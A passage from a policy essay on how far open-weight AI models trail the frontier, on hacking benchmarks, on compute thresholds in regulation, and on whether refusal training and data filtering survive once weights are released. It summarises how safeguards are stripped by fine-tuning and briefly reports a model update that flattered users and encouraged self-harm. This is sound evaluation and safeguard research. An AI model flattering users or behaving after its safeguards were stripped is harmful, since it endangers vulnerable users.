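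So distillation probably explains part of the catching up, and a larger part in narrow skills such as programming than overall. A developer cannot prevent distillation by keeping its methods secret, because anyone who can use the service can collect the model's answers.

### Is it better to publish less?

Nick Bostrom considered both the benefits and the risks of faster imitation in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology, but he worried about a later race to build very advanced AI. Suppose the leading developer is a year ahead and needs six extra months to make its system safe. It can do that work and still finish first, but if publication has cut its lead to two months, it has to choose between the safety work and winning.

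Bostrom thought it was probably good for developers to share safety techniques and be open about their goals, but that sharing code, scientific findings and possibly information about capabilities could make the race between developers closer. He also thought openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI and easier for outsiders to contribute to safety research.

The GPT-3 case suggests Bostrom was right to include capabilities, since OpenAI's results did more than its training details to bring Google and DeepMind into the race. This is a problem for overseers, who need to know what models can do. A developer could show its results to a regulator privately, but then independent researchers could not check them.

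*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is about misuse rather than competition. Shevlane and Dafoe ask what determines whether publishing research does more to help attackers cause harm or to help defenders prevent it. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they have the resources to look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere.

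In computer security, these factors often favour publication. Once a flaw in a program is known, the maker can write a fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion without checking that it fits AI. For example, nobody can send out a fix that stops people from believing a convincing fake message.

A paper on training methods gives most attackers very little help, because they cannot afford the compute or hire the engineers. The GPT-3 paper was useful mainly to well-funded developers, and Cottier counts nine comparable models before OPT-175B whose weights never became widely accessible. Meta then offered OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it, and Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of them could download it. A published method is most likely to help attackers indirectly, when another developer uses it to build a model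 and releases the weights.

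## How far behind the frontier are open models?

Someone who can't train a capable model has to wait for another developer to release one. This wait is fairly easy to measure, because models have release dates and test scores.

### Measuring a lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, take the open model's score on some test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates:

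lag = date the open weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score

Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scores 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November 2026. Raschka measured its lag at release from the first publicly available closed model with at least that score. That was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

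By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag at release measures how long closed developers had this level of capability to themselves, while the later figure measures how old a closed model has to be before the best open one is as good. Raschka's lags at release vary a lot: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

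Neither figure predicts when an open model will match the leading model as of 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Nobody can calculate that lag until an open model reaches the same score, so a measured lag can look short just after the leading models have improved sharply.

### Estimates of general capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the frontier by an average of about 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The estimate uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 only after about 14 months, but Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for several weeks in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

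In May 2026 Epoch AI did a similar calculation for the first five months of the year and found a lag of four months. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples.

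This rule is generous because it counts an open model as level even if it is probably a little worse. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises from four months to six. The increase from three months to four is well within the first estimate's margin of error, so it is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

Other estimates range more widely. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months using data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks would take a person. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert judges that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

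Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different tests. When Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, it matched a one-month-old model on Epoch AI's index and a 71-day-old one on Raschka's. But SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which averages a few benchmarks from each period, treats it as the model that closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older system.

Predicting the lag is even riskier. In *Prediction*, Dborin discussed a plot of the lag on an Artificial Analysis index, under a headline that gave 3 December 2026 as the release date of a frontier open model. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind the frontier.

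### Why the estimates may be wrong

The questions in a public benchmark are on the internet, so a model may learn the answers by accident, or its developers may keep adjusting it until its score improves. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models do more of this, because their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do. Its estimate that open models are four months behind the frontier may therefore be too low.

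One analysis of 17 benchmarks estimated that open models lagged closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long open models took to cross each threshold after a closed model had. Some of the private benchmarks were not completely private, and the analysis left out many thresholds because nobody had tested all the relevant models.

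The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a similar discrepancy in GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Claude Opus 4.8's. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI wrote. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

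CAISI also gave the same tests to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |
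| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 98.6% | 99.5% |

GLM-5.2 had practically caught up on the tests in the last two rows, but both models score near the maximum on them, so these tests can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. An index that weights such tests heavily will understate the lag on difficult work.

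The measured lag is also too short because it leaves out unreleased models. Raschka counts only closed models the public could use, and notes that companies may have privately reached the same scores earlier. Epoch AI can rate a model only if it has enough public benchmark results. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, those months don't appear in either estimate.

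Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. Evaluators may fail to get the best out of a model, a problem known as weak elicitation. GLM-5.2's scores on CAISI's mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. An open model can also do badly if it is set up wrongly. To rule this out, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. Not every evaluator is so careful, and a skilled user with plenty of time might get more out of an open model than a quick test does.

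### The lag in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is its first published estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

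The first of AISI's two kinds of test consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. The easiest 18 were for people with some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 were for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

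In the second kind of test, the model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates this would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

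Open models may therefore be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI considers this evidence weaker because it has far fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

The open models were much cheaper to use. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices:

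| Model | Cost per task | Cost of a 100-million-token attack on the network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | $85 |

Each pair has its own set of tasks, so the costs per task are comparable only within a pair. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, somebody could make about 45 with V4-Pro. That is an advantage on tasks V4-Pro can do, but it helps less with a long attack if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step. People who run the weights on their own or rented machines will pay a different price from the advertised one.

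CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 agree with AISI's first test. CAISI judged the model similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, which implies a lag of four months. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot AI released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score counts how many of 16 achievements it reaches, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, which is the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3's score reflects only partial progress, because it never managed to run its own code, whereas the most capable closed models did so for 20 of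 the 41 flaws on average.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes call these results preliminary, and they ran fewer tests than usual because of how K3 was hosted. Still, K3 scored 0 out of 41 where the leaders scored 20, a larger gap than most people would expect from its lag of only 95 days on Raschka's general index.

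The latest estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. On a version of the ECI built from hacking tests, GLM-5.3 matches the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, a lag near the top of AISI's range. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests on different models, so the higher figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since July.

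### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed, and warns that its estimate of the lag might not hold for such large jumps. If the estimate did hold, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

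In late June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) prematurely claimed that open-weight models "have closed the gap" with the frontier. GLM-5.2, probably the best open model at the time, was far behind Mythos Preview on both hacking tests in CAISI's table. Kimi K3 did not close the gap in July either.

GLM-5.3 came much closer to the frontier. Z.ai announced it in August and at first gave access only to selected security partners. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only those two scored higher. Z.ai had overstated GLM-5.2's coding ability, which is a reason to want outside tests of GLM-5.3.

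Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete attacks without human help, and concluded that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) is slightly more cautious, using the word "Nears" in its title. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open competitors, but also in its own model looking unmatched, and it knows better than anyone what Mythos Preview can do.

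If coming close to Mythos Preview counts as matching it, the lag was four to six months, depending on whether it is measured to Z.ai's announcement or to Anthropic's tests. That fits AISI's range. Barry's estimate of six to seven months leaves more room for doubt. Counting back from the estimate's publication in October gives roughly the date Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but counting back from GLM-5.3's launch gives January or February, when the closed frontier was lower. An open model has therefore come close to Mythos Preview at building attacks after about the expected lag, but it is less clear that one has matched it at hacking in general.

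### What a lag says about danger

The threat from an attacker using an open model depends on what that model can do, not on how far it lags behind closed models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminals who run a capable model privately could use it to manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in, even if a better model exists elsewhere. Epoch AI later had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

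A constant lag can also conceal a growing difference in ability. Suppose the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every T months. A lag of L months then means that they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/T)

Mozilla's figures of 4.4 months for the lag and 5.5 months for the doubling time put the frontier ahead of open models by a factor of 1.74. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the factor would be about 3. Open models would then be further behind in capability, but defenders would have more to worry about because those models would also be improving twice as fast.

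The tests differ from real attacks. In "The Last Ones", no security staff try to stop the intruder, no alarms go off, and the designers deliberately included a route for the intruder to follow. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if given initial access. Their conclusion does not extend to better-defended targets such as banks.

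The institutes also tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off to see what they could do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A weaker open model may already be more useful to a criminal whose requests a closed model would refuse, and the lag in months doesn't capture this.

We can't infer the lag in biology from the lag in hacking, as AISI cautions. SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This estimate is much rougher than the estimates for hacking.

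Governments and companies that treat the lag as time to prepare may have less than four months, because that figure is an average. Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model after about one month.

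## How much computing power does harmful use need?

Governments often use computing power as a stand-in for danger. The EU AI Act singles out models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and the United States restricts exports of powerful chips. Such rules will miss models that run on a gaming PC, even if criminals can do harm with them. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) argues that criminals can already do this. The paper covers low-compute models, defined as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

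### How fast models are shrinking

Puri downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models released by then whose average was above a given threshold and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For a threshold of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

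Model sizes also fell at the four other score levels Puri examined, which were between 30% and 50%, but the tenfold figure applies only to the 35% level. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, and the data seem to end around May 2025, so the study doesn't cover today's much stronger models.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a similar estimate, that capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, or grows about elevenfold a year (2^(12/3.5) ≈ 11). But Li found that this holds for skills such as reasoning and not for knowledge of facts. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store it. Li asked models of many sizes 1,400 factual questions, from easy to very obscure, and bigger models scored higher. Among 100 open models with known dates, scores at a given model size rose by about 0.1 percentage points a month, which is statistically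 indistinguishable from zero. The doubling trend would have predicted 1.3.

A small model from 2026 may therefore reason as well as a much larger one from 2023 but know far less about obscure subjects. Its user can partly make up for this gap by giving it documents or letting it search the web. The gap hardly matters for writing fake posts, but it matters more to somebody who needs expert knowledge and doesn't know which documents to look for.

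### Four simulated campaigns

Puri then estimated how much computing power an attacker would need to repeat some well-known kinds of abuse with small open models.

| Campaign | Modelled on | Output | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Email fraud | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens, and two images | 15–30 days |
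| Voice cloning | Phone scams that imitate a relative's voice | One turn of a live conversation | 1–2 seconds |
| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nudes from ordinary photographs | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |

To find out how much work each output takes, Puri ran small text, image and speech models on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The speed an attacker needs is then

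speed = total work for all the outputs / time allowed

Puri repeated this calculation many times with random values from the ranges in the table, then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for extra work, such as researching victims or reasoning before each answer. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would still be enough for any of the campaigns. US export controls did not cover the V100.

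A rough calculation supports this. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token. The largest disinformation campaign, with 100,000 posts of 100 tokens from a model with 30 billion parameters, takes

2 × 30 billion × 10 million = 6 × 10^17 operations

Over 15 days, that is about 5 × 10^11 operations a second, only a few per cent of what one V100 can do.

Puri argues that governments would disrupt ordinary work if they restricted these smaller amounts of computing power too, and reports that five common business and academic workloads each need more compute than any of the campaigns. The paper's own numbers don't fully support that comparison. By the calculation above, the disinformation campaign takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations, depending on the size of the model and the length of the posts.

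| Ordinary workload | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18–10^19 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17–10^18 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car, 4 hours | 10^16–10^17 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email, 8 hours | 10^14–10^15 |
| Transcribing calls in a 20-seat call centre, 8 hours | 10^13–10^14 |

Only the advertising system clearly needs more computing power than the campaign, and the last two workloads need less. The email figure is also too low because of a multiplication error (1,000 employees with 100 emails each, at 100 tokens per email, make 10 million tokens, not 800,000), but correcting it only raises the workload to the bottom of the campaign's range. Puri's practical conclusion holds despite these errors. A limit strict enough to stop the disinformation campaign would also stop a modest piece of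 protein research.

### Are small models good enough?

The simulation shows that an attacker could produce this much material cheaply, but it assumes that the material would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved this for models under 30 billion parameters, and that high benchmark scores don't guarantee usefulness.

Some direct evidence supports the assumption. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues that Puri cites, an open model with 7 billion parameters wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of many larger models. In other experiments, people recognised fake faces and fake voices from small models only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The evidence on fraudulent emails is less direct, because it comes from Claude 3.5, a much larger closed model. Puri argues that small open models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on a leaderboard where people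 vote for the answer they prefer, but a model that ranks higher there is not necessarily better at writing fraudulent emails.

Computing power was also not the main obstacle in the original cases. The accounts that posted about Brexit and the criminals who defrauded Ubiquiti managed without modern language models. Puri's email simulation assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, and getting that access may be the hardest part. So the study is good evidence that a lack of chips won't stop such campaigns, but it doesn't show how many more campaigns small models will cause.

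None of the four campaigns is catastrophic, so the result can't be assumed to hold for harms that are. Fake posts and emails require a lot of fairly easy work, which a small model can do if it has enough time. Breaking into a well-defended network or developing a weapon requires difficult work, and many weak attempts may not achieve what one good attempt would. Puri suggests that designing a pathogen might also need little compute, but did not simulate this.

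### What fits on a home computer

Puri compared the speed of chips, but a model also has to fit in memory. The space its weights take up is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each, a process called quantisation, reduces the model to a quarter of the size and usually makes it slightly worse. The table applies the formula to Amazon's Ergo, Kimi K3 and the smallest and largest open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

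| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest K2-Horizon | 1.1 billion | 2.2 GB | 0.5 GB |
| A model at Puri's limit | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| Largest K2-Horizon | 379 billion | 758 GB | 190 GB |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. A 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter fits on it, with room for the working memory that long conversations need. Kimi K3 is far too large for the card. Moonshot AI already publishes it at 4 bits, and the 1.56-terabyte download would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090s. Kimi K3's model card lists a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips as compatible hardware.

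Kimi K3 needs much less computation than a model of its size usually would. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights are divided into groups, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, which leaves only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters active. It does about 3.5 times as much computation per token as an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model but needs 93 times as much memory. A user without enough memory can keep part of the model on disk and load it as needed, but the model then answers very slowly.

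### Renting instead of buying

People who can't run a large open model at home can pay someone else to run it. On the day Moonshot AI released K3's weights, Willison (2026) found seven providers already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Fortune (2026) gives output prices of $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Generating the 10 million tokens in Puri's largest disinformation campaign would therefore cost about $150 with K3, $44 with GLM-5.2 or $9 with DeepSeek V4, plus a little for the prompts.

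At these prices, the cost of hardware does not prevent campaigns of this size. Renting does change who can see the work, however. A company that sells access to a model can record requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. A customer can avoid some of this by renting a bare machine and loading the weights onto it, but the machine's owner still has a payment record and can switch the machine off. Someone running a small model at home leaves no such records, which probably helps a criminal more than the money saved.

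### When frontier performance reaches the desktop

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In May 2025, for example, DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The distilled model scored 61% on the science test GPQA Diamond and 74% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 60% and 74% eight months earlier. At 4 bits per parameter, the distilled model's weights take up about 4 GB.

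Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer, because benchmark tuning is especially common among small models. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B is a likely example in Epoch's own data. It matched o1-mini on GPQA Diamond with a score of 61%, but scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, far below o1-mini.

The estimate is also more than a year old, and the best open models have since become far too big for a gaming card. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old closed model. If both judgements are right, models that run on a desktop will trail the closed frontier by about two years, much longer than Epoch AI estimated for 2025. This is one speaker's forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 lag still holds for the most demanding tasks.

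### Thresholds on training compute

A training compute threshold is a simple way to decide which models need extra attention. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the model's provider then has extra legal duties. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

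The standard estimate of training compute, which *Dion3* (2026) uses, is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The smallest K2-Horizon model has about 0.9 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers, and trained on about 5.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3 × 10^22 operations, less than a three-hundredth of the EU threshold. A model with 30 billion parameters could train on 55 trillion tokens and still stay under the line. Much larger projects can too. *Thomson* (2026) reports 4.6 × 10^23 operations for the larger of its two main models and concludes that neither triggers the stricter EU rules.

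Developers can calculate a model's training compute themselves, and they know roughly what it will be before training starts. This is cheaper than any test of dangerous capabilities and can be done earlier. But training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

Training keeps getting more efficient. Epoch AI calculates from its capabilities index that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations to reach would take about 5 × 10^22 three years later. DeepSeek R1, at an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, was already under the EU threshold.

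Developers can also start from someone else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. In distillation, the formula for the student model's compute excludes the compute used to train the teacher model.

A further weakness is longer inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU and US thresholds take no account of how much computation people use when they run a model. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 10% of its attempts. If it tries 20 times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

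1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

although nobody has trained it any further. Ansari suggests that a capability which requires 10^26 training operations in a single attempt might require only 10^24 with enough extra inference. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and the method works best when a computer can check which attempt succeeded. It also makes each task more expensive, so an attacker with one gaming card can't take it very far.

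Specialised biological models can fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a model that designs proteins. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. ESM3 generates proteins, so it probably doesn't count, however capable it is. The paper puts its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. It attributes that figure to the smallest version, which anyone can download, but the figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. By the standard formula, the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, took less than 10^22 operations. The downloadable version therefore falls below both thresholds,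 not just the higher one, as the paper's figure implies. The Commission can still designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk when it is below the 10^25 threshold, but ESM3 would first have to qualify as general-purpose.

### Where should the line be?

Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but it would have serious drawbacks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. Four name specific limits, with bans starting between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The strictest also requires licensing or monitoring from 10^22, a threshold that would cover the smallest K2-Horizon model, which can run on a phone. A new threshold also could not affect the small models that people have already downloaded.

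In Europe, by contrast, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and letting developers argue that their model doesn't belong above it. The law requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary as algorithms and hardware improve. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. A fixed threshold can thus be too low and too high at once, because it catches more models that are no longer exceptional as budgets grow and misses a growing number of capable ones as efficiency improves.

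The best argument for keeping a threshold is that the most dangerous capabilities still tend to appear first in the largest models. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the developers who spend most on compute can therefore address the most severe risks "at least for a time". In hacking, Mythos Preview came months before any comparable open model. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

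This argument and Puri's are compatible because they concern different harms. Small models are probably already adequate for mass-produced fraud and disinformation, and a rule about large training runs can do almost nothing about those harms. For harms that need the best available model, regulators can use a threshold to decide which developers to examine first. Ansari likewise considers thresholds useful as a first screen but insufficient without later checks. This screen is most valuable before a release, when a developer that finds a dangerous capability can still keep the weights private.

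## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Some safeguards stop working as soon as a developer publishes a model's weights. Others are built into the model and last until somebody removes them. How long they last depends mainly on whether the developer taught the model to withhold dangerous knowledge or kept the model from learning it.

### What a release removes

Filters, monitoring, account bans and withdrawal work only on the developer's own service, not on downloaded copies. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) puts that model's downloads at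 over 3 million a month.

Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off. Tse and colleagues still see some value in publishing one, because filters prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give businesses something to build on.

Two kinds of safeguard are part of the weights. One is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. The other is a lack of dangerous knowledge, since a model can't readily explain something it never learned.

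Someone with the weights can undo refusal training, usually at little cost, and then share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to make one. Refusals can also weaken by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may make the model less safe without noticing.

Refusal training is fragile because it mostly changes which requests the model refuses and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger. Tests of refusals therefore reveal little about what an open model could do for a determined user. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals, it used prompts alone and called the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

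### Removing the knowledge

The most promising alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some with unfiltered data.

Their filter started with a keyword search, which flagged about 8% of the pre-training documents. The strictest version removed everything the search flagged. Another version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

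O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that didn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

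O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether an adversary could restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on related biology papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as models whose safeguards were added after pre-training. Further training on harmless data didn't affect the filtered models, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material.

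The full attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good data may be scarcer than computing power. Building the harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of an obstacle this is.

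### When the user supplies the knowledge

The most serious limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but none of the defences they tried, alone or combined, held against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

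How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. But a capable model might still help them apply it. Someone also has to find the right paper first. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models. They knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field can use a search engine to match one that has it.

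### How far filtering extends

*Deep Ignorance* used models far weaker than today's best, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that it works better, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Instead of discarding whole documents, they hid individual medical tokens, which let the model keep learning from the rest of the page. They measured the effect as

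slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

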